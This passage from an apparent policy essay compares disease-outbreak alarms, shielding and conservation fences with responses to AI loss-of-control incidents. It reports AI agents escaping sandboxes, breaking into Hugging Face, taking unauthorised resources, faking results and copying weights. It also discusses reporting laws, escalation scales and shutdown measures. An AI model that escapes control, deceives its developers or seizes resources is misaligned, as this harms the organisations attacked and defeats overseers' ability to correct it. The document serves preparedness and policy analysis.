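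The official response may have discouraged other companies from reporting their own cases. The Australian government began to examine whether OpenAI had committed a crime. After the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general opened an investigation and Alabama's sent a subpoena. Officials had good grounds to act, but a company that expects the same treatment whether it comes forward or gets caught gains little by coming forward. Albanese, the Australian prime minister, did publicly treat disclosure as a separate issue, criticising the delay and manner of notification as well as the breach.

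In September OpenAI gave itself six business days to publish such incidents if they are ready for disclosure and twelve if they need minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, almost four weeks before Australians heard about the portal. OpenAI can change or ignore these deadlines, and it decides when an incident is ready. According to PYMNTS, the company says the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour.

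### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have written reporting rules for the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
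|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer knows of the incident or has good reason to believe in it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm |
| Trigger | Death or injury after a loss of control or a theft of weights, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer outside an evaluation | Nearly the same | Disrupted critical infrastructure (2 days), a serious cybersecurity breach (5), a death (10), or other serious harm (15) |
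| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | None in the code. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's 72-hour deadline is the strictest in the United States, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, treats it as a marked departure from California's, but what triggers a report matters more than the deadline. At a hearing in August, a California official said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains, the law excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. The attack probably would not have required a report in New York either, because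 its triggers are so similar. Except in cases of deception, where a materially higher risk of catastrophe is enough, both laws require actual harm before a company must report, as if doctors had to report a new virus only after it had injured or killed a patient.

The European code comes closer to an early warning because it explicitly counts cyberattacks and a model's copying of its own weights as serious breaches. But the duty in the AI Act applies to models that a company has placed on the market, and OpenAI says the main model in the attack was an internal one. That doesn't settle whether the duty applied, since some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Cases without measurable harm also have no obvious deadline, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, though OpenAI filed that report anyway.

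Even a perfectly drafted trigger would have changed little in July if the five-day deadline ran from when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, because the company published its statement a day later. A rule would have gained time only if it covered the sandbox escapes in May and June, before any outsider had suffered damage. The code calls for data on such near misses, but only in reports about serious incidents that have already happened.

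All three reporting deadlines also run from when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that reads its logs carefully takes on duties that a careless one avoids. Subsidies tied to reporting can discourage surveillance in much the same way. The reports go to government offices, and none of the three sets of rules requires the developer to tell the organisation whose systems its agents broke into, although other laws may.

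None of these laws rewards early reporting, but some provisions make it less risky for companies. California exempts the reports from public records requests, so a company can notify the state without immediately alerting customers and competitors. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the copies lawmakers receive may have trade secrets blacked out. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised summary once a year, which is far too slow for anyone to act within a containment window of weeks. In Europe, the Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether that will hold in practice.

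Fines give companies a reason to report incidents, but the American ones are small. The laws reserve most of their duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so for these companies a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A fine deters even less if regulators are unlikely to discover an unreported incident. SB 53 may help more by letting employees and members of the public report incidents to the state, which makes discovery more likely even if the company stays silent.

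American aviation shows how a law could reward reporting. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. An AI law could similarly waive or reduce fines for a developer that reports an escape within three days, including one that did no harm. The developer should still have to pay for any damage to outsiders. Otherwise, like a farmer who is fully compensated for losses, it would have no financial reason to invest in prevention.

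## When an official emergency declaration comes, and whether it is heeded

Reporting an outbreak doesn't oblige anyone to act. For diseases, the next step is for the WHO's Director-General to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. Phelan and Gostin (2025) write in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* that by the 1990s the regulations covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Governments widened them to all health hazards in 2005, after SARS showed that a fixed list was poorly suited to new threats.

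### From a report to an alarm

A government that finds an outbreak must assess whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO can also follow up reports from doctors or journalists, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

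An event qualifies as a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) if it is extraordinary, puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease, and may need a coordinated international response. The Director-General consults the affected country, which has no veto, and normally asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts for advice. The committee meets in private. Directors-General have almost always followed its advice. The exception was in July 2022, when nine members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox, six supported it, and the Director-General declared one anyway.

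A declaration obliges countries to do very little. The Director-General issues recommendations, for example on screening travellers, but governments don't have to follow them, and they expire after three months unless he renews them. A government that goes further and turns away travellers or goods must give the WHO its reasons, but nobody can penalise it if those reasons are poor. A declaration therefore works mainly by attracting attention and money.

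### Nine alarms

The WHO declared nine public health emergencies of international concern (PHEICs) between 2009 and November 2026. The delays in the table depend on which event counts as the first notice. For Zika, that event is Brazil's report of a rise in birth defects, and for mpox in central Africa, it is a WHO bulletin about the outbreak.

| Outbreak | First notice | PHEIC declared | Delay |
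|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 13 days |
| Polio | No single date | 5 May 2014 | Not measurable |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days |
| Zika and birth defects | 30 October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 94 days |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 days |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
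| Mpox, many countries | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 days |
| Mpox, central Africa | 23 November 2023 | 14 August 2024 | 265 days |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | By 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | At least 2 days |

The median delay, excluding polio and the 2026 outbreak, is 94 days. A threat that doubled every four days would grow almost tenfold in 13 days, the shortest measured delay, and about twelve-million-fold in 94 days if it never ran out of hosts.

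The 2026 declaration looks much faster. WAM's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo, Uganda a global public health emergency* (2026) reports that Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, published case figures on a Friday and the WHO declared a PHEIC that Sunday. The Director-General didn't wait for the Emergency Committee, which was to meet afterwards, according to dpa-AFX's *Ebola Outbreak In Central Africa Declared International Emergency*. All eight earlier declarations followed committee meetings.

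But a quick declaration can't make up for slow detection. Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026) reports that one Congolese province had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths the day before the declaration. Two infected travellers had already reached Uganda's capital, and the WHO thought the true outbreak might be larger. Bundibugyo virus caused the outbreak, and no approved vaccine existed for it.

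### Ebola in 2014

Guinea's Ebola outbreak had spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone well before the WHO declared an emergency. Internal documents that the Associated Press later obtained show that senior WHO staff discussed a declaration in early June 2014. According to one memo, the affected countries might see a declaration as a hostile act. Over the next two months, reported cases rose from about 500 to more than 1,700.

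The WHO declared the Ebola epidemic an international emergency less than three weeks after a sick traveller carried the virus to Lagos by air, and within days of the evacuation of two infected American aid workers to the United States. Critics concluded that the WHO had acted only when the disease threatened richer countries. Large-scale help followed the declaration, including a special United Nations mission and American troops who built treatment centres. More than 11,000 people died before the epidemic ended in 2016.

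### COVID-19 in 2020

When the Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, its members split almost evenly. Those against a declaration pointed to the small number of cases abroad. Several also disliked having only two options, emergency or no emergency, and the committee suggested an intermediate level of alert. It met again a week later, when China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 18 other countries had 83 between them. This time it supported a declaration, and the Director-General made one the same day.

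At the doubling time that Pekar and colleagues used for Wuhan, an unchecked outbreak would have roughly tripled during that week. Most governments then took far longer to respond to the declaration than the committee had taken to recommend it. Many restricted travel from China, against the WHO's advice, but did little to expand testing or prepare hospitals. They took the threat more seriously after 11 March, when the Director-General called the outbreak a pandemic, although the word then had no legal force under the regulations. The 41 days between the two announcements were long enough for ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase.

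The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the international response, blamed both the governments and the regulations, which it said "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action" (quoted in Phelan and Gostin). The panel wanted the WHO to take precautions against a new pathogen before anyone could prove how it spread.

### Mpox in 2024

After the slow response to Ebola, African governments set up Africa CDC, and in 2022 they gave it the power to declare a continental emergency. It first used this power on 13 August 2024, as a more dangerous form of mpox spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to countries that had never had the disease. The WHO declared a PHEIC the next day. Africa CDC may have led the WHO to act sooner, but the WHO had already convened its emergency committee.

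African officials presented their declaration as a way to stop depending on decisions made in Geneva. Its legal basis was weak. Africa CDC's statute doesn't define a continental emergency, so the expert group that advised on the declaration had to draw up its own criteria. Africa CDC and the WHO soon agreed on a joint plan and budget, but neither had enough vaccine or money of its own. Congo received its first vaccines on 5 September, three weeks after the declarations, and began vaccinating people a month later.

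### How consistently committees decide

Lucia Mullen and colleagues (2020) examined 66 Emergency Committee statements about nine outbreaks to see how each committee had applied the three criteria. They found that committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely and inconsistently, and often failed to say which ones an outbreak had met.

During the Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo, the WHO's emergency committee advised three times against declaring an international emergency before supporting a declaration in July 2019. In April it cited the lack of international spread, although the definition of an emergency requires only a risk of spread. By the June meeting the virus had reached Uganda, but the committee still advised against a declaration. The acting chair said a declaration would offer little and might do a lot of harm through border closures and lost trade. That worry is sensible, but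 it isn't one of the three criteria for a declaration. Mark Eccleston-Turner and Clare Wenham (2021) argue that decisions like these have been more political than the law allows.

The regulations' latest amendments make the rules for committees clearer, but Phelan and Gostin find that they don't substantially change how the committees work.

### Late alarms and false ones

In June 2019, the WHO committee was weighing the risk of declaring an emergency too late, which would give the outbreak time to outgrow the response, against the risk of a false alarm. A false alarm needlessly deprives the affected country of trade and visitors, and people may pay less attention to the next warning. Contreras and colleagues warn that early signs of an outbreak are often indirect, so officials who act on them must explain the uncertainty or lose the public's trust when nothing happens.

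Suppose, with invented figures, that a declaration costs $2 billion in lost trade and travel whether or not the outbreak proves dangerous. If the outbreak is dangerous, a prompt declaration that governments heed well prevents $20 billion of damage. Declaring is worthwhile when the chance of a dangerous outbreak is above 10 per cent. If governments respond so weakly that the declaration prevents only $5 billion of damage, the chance has to be above 40 per cent. The cost stays the same because, as in February 2020, governments may restrict travel even when they ignore the rest of the advice. An organisation whose declarations go unheeded therefore has a reason to wait longer before making the next one.

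The WHO's fastest emergency declaration before 2026, for H1N1 influenza in 2009, brought accusations of overreaction. The virus spread around the world but was milder than many experts had feared, and governments were left with vaccine they didn't need. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about six million people. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the WHO and governments of wasting money and spreading unjustified fear, and journalists revealed that some of the WHO's advisers had ties to drug companies. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions.

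H1N1 met the three criteria for a PHEIC, none of which requires a disease to be severe, so the declaration was sound. The WHO also ran a separate scale of pandemic phases, based on how far a virus had spread, and many people took its highest phase to mean a deadly pandemic. Some observers think this experience made the WHO more hesitant to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014. That is plausible, but the fear of offending the affected countries would be enough to explain the delay.

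A correct alarm can look false if the response works. In Pekar and colleagues' simulations of COVID-19, about seven in ten outbreaks died out on their own. If officials had acted on the first case in every simulated outbreak and stopped them all, nobody could have told which responses had been unnecessary.

Comparing places that responded differently can help show whether a response was excessive. After a traveller infected with Ebola reached Lagos in July 2014, Nigerian health workers traced nearly 900 contacts and stopped the outbreak at 20 cases. Because Liberia had more than 10,000 cases, few people thought Nigeria had overreacted. An AI developer that shut down a dangerous agent within an hour might have no such comparison. Rerunning the agent in a sandbox would be only a rough substitute.

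### The pandemic emergency

Amendments that took effect on 19 September 2025 created a new highest level of alert, the pandemic emergency. It is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely across several countries, overwhelmed their health systems and seriously disrupted society or the economy, or is at high risk of doing these things. The disease must also require rapid international action involving whole governments and societies. The Director-General declares a pandemic emergency by the same procedure as an ordinary PHEIC. Phelan and Gostin note that the new label brings no separate powers under the regulations.

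Member states rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" for events that fall short of a PHEIC, so the reform didn't provide the intermediate level that the committee had wanted in January 2020. The reform does allow the Director-General to act when the risk of a pandemic is high, before one is under way, but the 2026 Ebola outbreak did not meet the conditions.

Eleven countries rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said they first needed parliamentary approval. The other four seem to have had political objections, mostly that the regulations interfered with their sovereignty. It is unclear what a pandemic emergency would mean for a country that has never accepted the term.

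### Who could declare an AI emergency

No international official has the power to declare an AI emergency, and governments haven't agreed what would count as one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks lacked a consistent approach to escalation, and experts disagreed about which warning signs mattered most. The study recommends a shared definition of loss of control with criteria for detecting it, and escalation procedures that developers practise regularly. It also recommends that governments track computing resources and protect employees who report dangers. Participants in European crisis exercises also wanted officials to agree on escalation thresholds before a crisis,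 according to RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes such thresholds. It lists seven kinds of behaviour to watch for, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Its scale starts at zero, when nobody has observed any of these behaviours, and has five warning levels above that.

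| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 1, low | Warning behaviours appear only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in systems in everyday use, or several studies finding the same behaviour |
| 3, high | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more warning behaviours together |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that operate outside their limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
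| 5, emergency | Controls and corrections have failed and harm is occurring at scale, or a system has successfully pursued its own aims across connected systems |

The think tank took no position on the current level. Reasonable people could rate the attack on Hugging Face, five months later, very differently. It began during an evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but the agents also broke into a real company, took resources nobody had given them and faked results, which arguably puts it at Level 4. A committee using this scale could easily be as inconsistent as the WHO's. The scale also measures how serious incidents are but not how quickly they are multiplying. Ten copies that double every hour are more urgent than a hundred that don't spread, even if the ten have done less harm so far.

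In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Jon Truby uses the health regulations as one of his models. He would define an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that risks severe harm across borders and is too much for any one country to handle. Officials could declare one even if they only suspected AI was involved, because the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage. Truby wants the United Nations to oversee the system, with a named coordinator, a simple severity scale and contact points staffed around the clock. He doesn't think this requires a new agency.

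Allowing officials to act on suspicion would save time, but it would also risk false alarms like the one in November 2026, when ordinary outages led to talk of superintelligence. Truby's other condition, that an AI incident must exceed a country's capacity, could delay a declaration until the containment window in that country had closed. A PHEIC requires only a risk to other countries and a possible need for cooperation.

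*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes an earlier trigger. Most incidents would be assessed against eight criteria, but a few kinds would go straight to international escalation before anyone had confirmed harm. These include the theft or escape of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over its system. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. Some much smaller incidents might too, depending on how much control a developer must lose to trigger escalation. An international body that received dozens of these alerts a month would soon have to ignore some.

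Chatham House (2026), the British policy institute, proposes giving government AI safety and security institutes a formal role in crises, with democratic oversight and triggers set in advance. These institutes have more technical knowledge than most UN bodies, but each answers to one government. China has begun to plan for AI emergencies at home. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI in September 2025.

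### A line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. After a summit between presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced the channel on 25 September, along with a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November.

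Neither government had said publicly what would count as an incident, and experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different ideas. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The summer's attacks would have met Triolo's standard but might not have met Chan's. Triolo added that each government would first need its own companies to report serious incidents to it.

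On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China had begun the dialogue and planned a channel for rapid warnings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Two days later the channel was still in development; EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) calls it "proposed".

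Even when it works, the channel will be equivalent to notification, the first step in the health system, and not to an emergency declaration. Two countries can cover most leading AI developers, but not all the places where a copied model might run. A third country whose hospitals were under attack would have no right to hear what the two told each other.

### What AI has and what it lacks

| Part of the health system | Nearest AI counterpart in late 2026 |
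|---|---|
| Governments must notify the WHO within 24 hours | A planned US–China channel with no public threshold |
| The WHO can follow up unofficial reports and demand a reply | Journalists and researchers ask questions, but no international body can demand an answer |
| An agreed definition of an emergency | Several competing proposals |
| A committee of outside experts | National AI institutes have the expertise but no international mandate to advise on a declaration |
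| An official who can declare an emergency | None internationally |
| Recommendations to all countries | None tied to an alarm |

The lack of an official to declare an emergency matters less at the start of an AI incident than it would at the start of a disease outbreak, because developers and cloud providers can switch agents off without a declaration. An official alarm becomes more useful once agents are on many other people's machines. A provider might then have to suspend thousands of paying customers because of a warning from abroad, and its lawyers would want to know who had the authority to request the suspensions.

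The PHEIC's main weakness is that almost nothing has to happen after the declaration, and an AI alarm that copied it exactly would have the same weakness. An AI alarm could instead come with a few steps agreed in advance, much as Australia's plant pest deed settles who pays before a pest arrives. For example, cloud providers might agree to preserve their logs and suspend specified accounts for 72 hours while investigators checked the evidence. These steps would do little harm if the alarm proved false.

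## Protecting what matters most after containment fails

An official alarm may come too late, or governments may ignore it. Some writers therefore want to prepare early for asset protection, the last stage of the invasion curve. They accept that rogue AI systems may one day escape human control permanently, and ask which things people would most need to keep functioning. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

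*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) helps to define what needs protecting. People can lose control of a minor system and still achieve their larger goals, but sometimes the loss prevents them from achieving those goals too. For example, when the Titanic's captain lost control of the ship, many passengers died. A country could lose thousands of office computers to rogue agents and recover, as long as the agents did not also reach its power stations and hospitals.

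### Making a shutdown bearable

Gruetzemacher makes the strongest case for applying this approach to AI. In his "extremely costly" cases, responders would take away the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that the AI depends on. He also wants work done beforehand to turn "impossible" cases into merely costly ones.

He sorts the possible responses into three classes.

| Class | What responders restrict or shut down | Harm from the response itself |
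|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Small compared with the other two |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, cloud regions or networks | Broken supply chains, severe economic damage |
| 2 | Electricity and factories | Billions of people could lose medical care, food or water |

His automatic circuit breakers for accidents would resemble those that halt stock trading or shut down a nuclear reactor. His breakers are politically easy to use and quick to reset, and a damaged one should leave the systems disconnected. Against an adversary, harsher measures would need approval from more senior officials. He would rarely automate the harshest measures, because a false alarm would be catastrophic.

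Gruetzemacher thinks officials should take a class of measures when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measures would do. This is why he emphasises food, medicine and backup power. Suppose a national network shutdown would prevent $1 trillion of damage if the threat were real. If the shutdown costs $500 billion, officials need to be at least 50 per cent sure of the threat before ordering it. If shops and hospitals have prepared and it costs $100 billion, 10 per cent is enough. If investigators need two weeks to go from 10 to 50 per cent, and copies of the AI double every four days, the prepared country acts two weeks earlier, when there are about an eleventh as many copies as in the unprepared one.

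On this argument, resilience is partly a way to make containment work. Gruetzemacher thinks it also helps deter an AI from attempting a takeover, because the AI would have to account for a shutdown that people were willing to order. Deterrence works only on an AI that plans, and only if the threat of shutdown is credible. Food is probably the easiest place to start building resilience, since researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, but he says no state has acted on their findings.

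The framework has gaps, several of which Gruetzemacher points out himself. It leaves out how to detect an incident or confirm that it is real, and it barely covers international coordination. Class 1 measures also rely on the AI needing equipment that the authorities can reach, so they would do much less against small models scattered across home computers.

### Defences that rely on physical limits

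Gruetzemacher wants safeguards that no amount of intelligence can get around, so that "impossible" cases become recoverable. Robots might stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from equipment under human control. Power stations might have a physical off switch that nobody could override through a network, and restarting them might require two people.

He builds on *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, who also wrote the RAND study of global shutdown options, and Chad Heitzenrater. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers can base safeguards on those limits. In their example, Alice and Bob exchange messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them.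 As AIvan gains abilities, the pair move their encryption keys offline, shield their equipment against stray signals, and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, a string of random digits as long as the message, shared in advance and used only once. Without the pad, an eavesdropper can't work out the message, because every message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well.

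This kind of safety can be hard to achieve. To exchange a terabyte of data using the pad, Alice and Bob first have to deliver a terabyte of random digits by some safe route. The pad also doesn't help if AIvan already controls Alice's computer and reads the message before she encrypts it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect layers of defence to make an attack take more time and computing power, and to raise the chance that people notice it, but they don't promise perfect security.

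### What shielding achieved in Britain

Britain tried asset protection on people in 2020. The government's scientific advisers first discussed shielding on 13 March, and according to *Rationale for the shielding policy for clinically vulnerable people in the UK*, the policy was in place within ten days. Doctors and computer searches identified people with conditions such as severe lung disease or cancer, and letters told them to stay at home and keep apart even from their own families. *The cost of implementing the COVID-19 shielding policy in Wales* describes the support they were offered, including food parcels, medicine deliveries and, for many people who couldn't work from home, sick pay or most of their wages. The policy eventually covered more than 4 million people, and nobody had tested beforehand whether it would work.

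The EVITE Immunity project evaluated the UK's shielding policy in Wales. *Did the UK's public health shielding policy protect the clinically extremely vulnerable* (Snooks, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) compared 117,415 shielded people with the rest of the population. After a year, 5.9 per cent of the shielded group had a known infection, against 5.7 per cent of everyone else. But shielded people took more tests, which would have uncovered more of their infections. Among people who took a test, a smaller share of the shielded group tested positive.

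In the second phase, *Evaluation of the UK's COVID-19 public health policy "Shielding"* (Snooks, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) compared 123,293 shielded people with a group of similar size, matched by age, sex and earlier use of emergency and critical care.

| | Shielded | Matched group |
|---|---|---|
| Known infection within a year | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| Suspected hospital-acquired infection | 1.1% | 0.6% |
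| Death related to COVID-19 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Death from any cause | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Rated "fit" on a frailty index | 41.5% | 57.8% |

The shielded group had about 18 COVID-19 deaths per 100 known infections and the matched group had about 12, but this is weak evidence against shielding because the shielded group was frailer to begin with. The nearly equal infection rates are more troubling, because shielded people were more likely to report in a follow-up survey that they had strictly avoided contact. Most of the matched group were also under lockdown for months, so the study measures what shielding added to lockdown.

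Zarif, Joy and colleagues (2022), in *Shielding advice and its association with mortality in the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared people in England whose doctors had advised them to shield with people who had the same diagnoses but got no such advice. Those advised to shield were half as likely to die in the first three weeks, but 54 per cent more likely to die over the next nine weeks. COVID-19 usually takes weeks to kill, so shielding can hardly explain the early advantage, and the two groups probably differed from the start.

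The best evidence for shielding comes from a modelling study, *The impact of shielding on COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths* (2026). Filipe, van Leeuwen and colleagues used the health records of 24 million patients in England and a survey of how many people respondents met. They modelled what would have happened if shielded people had met as many others as everyone else their age did. They estimate that shielding prevented about 2,800 deaths among shielded people by December 2020, or 23 per cent, and about 4,500 in the whole population.

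The model assumes that fewer contacts mean fewer infections, so it was almost bound to find that shielding helped, and its results are sensitive to the number of contacts it assumes. But it can be reconciled with the Welsh study. If shielding cut infections by a quarter, about 8 per cent of the shielded group in Wales would have caught the virus without it, compared with 6.2 per cent of the matched group. A higher rate is plausible for people who had to visit hospital more often. Shielding probably helped, but it fell far short of full protection.

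### Carers, households and hospitals

People who need protection most also tend to need the most help from others. Suppose a frail person depends on five people, counting carers and family, and that each has a 25 per cent chance of passing on the virus if they catch it. If 20 per cent of the community catches it during a wave, the frail person's chance of infection is

1 − (1 − 0.20 × 0.25)⁵ ≈ 23 per cent

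If only 2 per cent of the community catches it, the chance falls to about 2.5 per cent, even though the household has done nothing differently. Filipe and colleagues similarly note that when the people who live with a shielded person cut their own contacts, that person's risk falls disproportionately.

Care homes have more of these links. A home with 40 staff is almost certain to have at least one infected worker in the larger wave, and has a 55 per cent chance even in the smaller one. The shielding policy excluded care home residents. Between early March and mid-June 2020, more than 19,000 of them died with COVID-19 in England and Wales, nearly three in ten of all residents who died in that period. Hospitals in England sent about 25,000 patients to care homes in one month that spring, and at first did not have to test them all. The High Court later ruled that policy unlawful. An official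 analysis traced fewer than 2 per cent of care home outbreaks to these patients. Testing was too scarce for that figure to be reliable, but staff probably brought the virus in more often than the patients did.

Hospitals also exposed their own patients to the virus. *The role of vaccination and healthcare acquisition in respiratory failure* describes an outbreak in Wales that began in January 2021, in which 151 of 323 patients had caught the virus in hospital. Snooks and colleagues conclude that any future shielding policy should come with effective measures against infection in healthcare.

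### Focused protection and its critics

In October 2020 Jay Bhattacharya, Sunetra Gupta and Martin Kulldorff proposed relying much more heavily on protecting vulnerable people. Their Great Barrington Declaration argued that lockdowns were doing serious harm, for instance through missed cancer screening and closed schools, and that the young and the poor bore most of it. Because old and infirm people were more than a thousand times as likely to die of COVID-19 as the young, the declaration recommended that people at low risk live normally and build up immunity through infection, while society concentrated on protecting those at high risk. Care homes would use staff who were already immune and test everyone else frequently. Retired people would have groceries delivered and meet their relatives outdoors.

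Another group of scientists replied in The Lancet later that month with the John Snow Memorandum. They argued that infection among the young would spread beyond them. In some regions as many as 30 per cent of people were vulnerable, and the scientists thought isolating so many for so long was practically impossible and highly unethical. They also saw no evidence that infection gave lasting immunity, so epidemics might keep returning. They wanted governments to suppress the virus until vaccines arrived.

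The declaration was right that the old faced a different risk from the young, and that lockdowns did harm. Its weakness was the boundary between the people it meant to protect and everyone else. Immune staff would have helped, but surveys that autumn suggested that only about one adult in twenty in England had antibodies. The number of people who needed protection was also a problem. Jani, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of COVID-19 outcomes among shielded and non-shielded populations*, report that doctors in the West of Scotland had advised 2 per cent of the population to shield, while another 27 per cent were at moderate risk. Snooks and colleagues cite a modelling study in which shielding failed, even with strict adherence, when the virus spread freely among everyone else. The review *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* describes another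 model in which protecting older people worked best alongside other measures.

The timing of the vaccine settled much of the dispute. Britain began vaccinating people in December 2020, two months after both documents appeared. If a vaccine had been ten years away, suppression would have been much harder to defend.

### Fences, islands and chosen trees

Conservationists have had clearer success than health officials because they can choose what goes inside the boundary. Cats and foxes have helped wipe out many of Australia's native mammals. By 2018 the country had 17 fenced reserves and about 100 islands without these predators, and several species survive mainly in these places.

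Fences need constant attention. At Maungatautari in New Zealand, a 47-kilometre fence surrounds about 3,400 hectares of forested mountain, and a falling tree can open a gap at any hour. As an invented example, a fence this size that costs $250,000 a kilometre to build, lasts 25 years, and needs $5,000 a kilometre each year for patrols and repairs would cost about $700,000 a year to maintain and eventually replace, or about $200 a hectare. A larger reserve costs less per hectare because doubling the length of a fence quadruples the area inside it, but a single gap then exposes four times as much land. Even with the fence at Maungatautari, mice still live inside the reserve.

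The sea is a barrier that needs no repairs, but rats can cross it by swimming or on boats. Ulva Island in southern New Zealand became free of rats in 1997, but rats have since returned. Rangers can remove them again if they find them early. In effect, each protected place has its own detection delay and containment window.

Protection can also make the protected more vulnerable. Animals that breed without predators may lose their wariness, and researchers at the Arid Recovery reserve in South Australia have put small numbers of cats in with native mammals to see whether the mammals would regain it. Similarly, engineers who cut a computer network off from the internet may stop updating it because nothing seems able to reach it. Malware on the first infected USB stick can then exploit many unpatched security flaws.

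Towns with emerald ash borer protect their ash trees one at a time. An injection of the insecticide emamectin benzoate kills nearly all the larvae in a tree for two years and often three. At about $200 per injection for a large tree, 20 years of protection costs between $1,400 and $2,000, about as much as felling and replacing the tree can cost. Injections make sense for a street lined with mature ashes, but they could never protect the roughly 8 billion ash trees in the United States. A town that cuts its budget for a few years can also lose trees it has already paid to protect for a decade.

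### When asset protection works

The successful cases have four things in common:

- **Few assets.** Responders can inject the best street trees or isolate 2 per cent of a population, but not a whole forest or a third of the country.
- **A boundary that somebody can guard.** A fence or a stretch of sea has few crossings. A care home has dozens every day.
- **Limited outside pressure.** If each attempt to cross a boundary has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the boundary survives 100 attempts about 90 per cent of the time, but 1,000 attempts only 37 per cent of the time.
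- **Lasting funds.** The costs continue for as long as the threat does.

Containment also helps protect assets, because it reduces the pressure on the boundary around them. Cutting the number of infected people, beetles or rogue agents outside tenfold protects the boundary as much as making each attempt to cross it ten times less likely to succeed. Giving up on containment to pay for protection can therefore leave those assets less safe.

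Escaped AI agents could put every important network under heavy pressure by making thousands of attempts an hour. The table compares four kinds of institution on the other conditions.

| | Few assets | Guardable boundary | Lasting funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Many substations, far fewer control centres | Partly, if crews can still work by hand | Usually, through electricity bills |
| Banks | Account records are compact | Good for backup copies, poor for payments | Yes |
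| Hospitals | Thousands of sites and devices | Poor | Often not |
| AI laboratories | A few companies and a few sets of weights | Possible, but the agents already work inside it | Yes, while investors keep paying |

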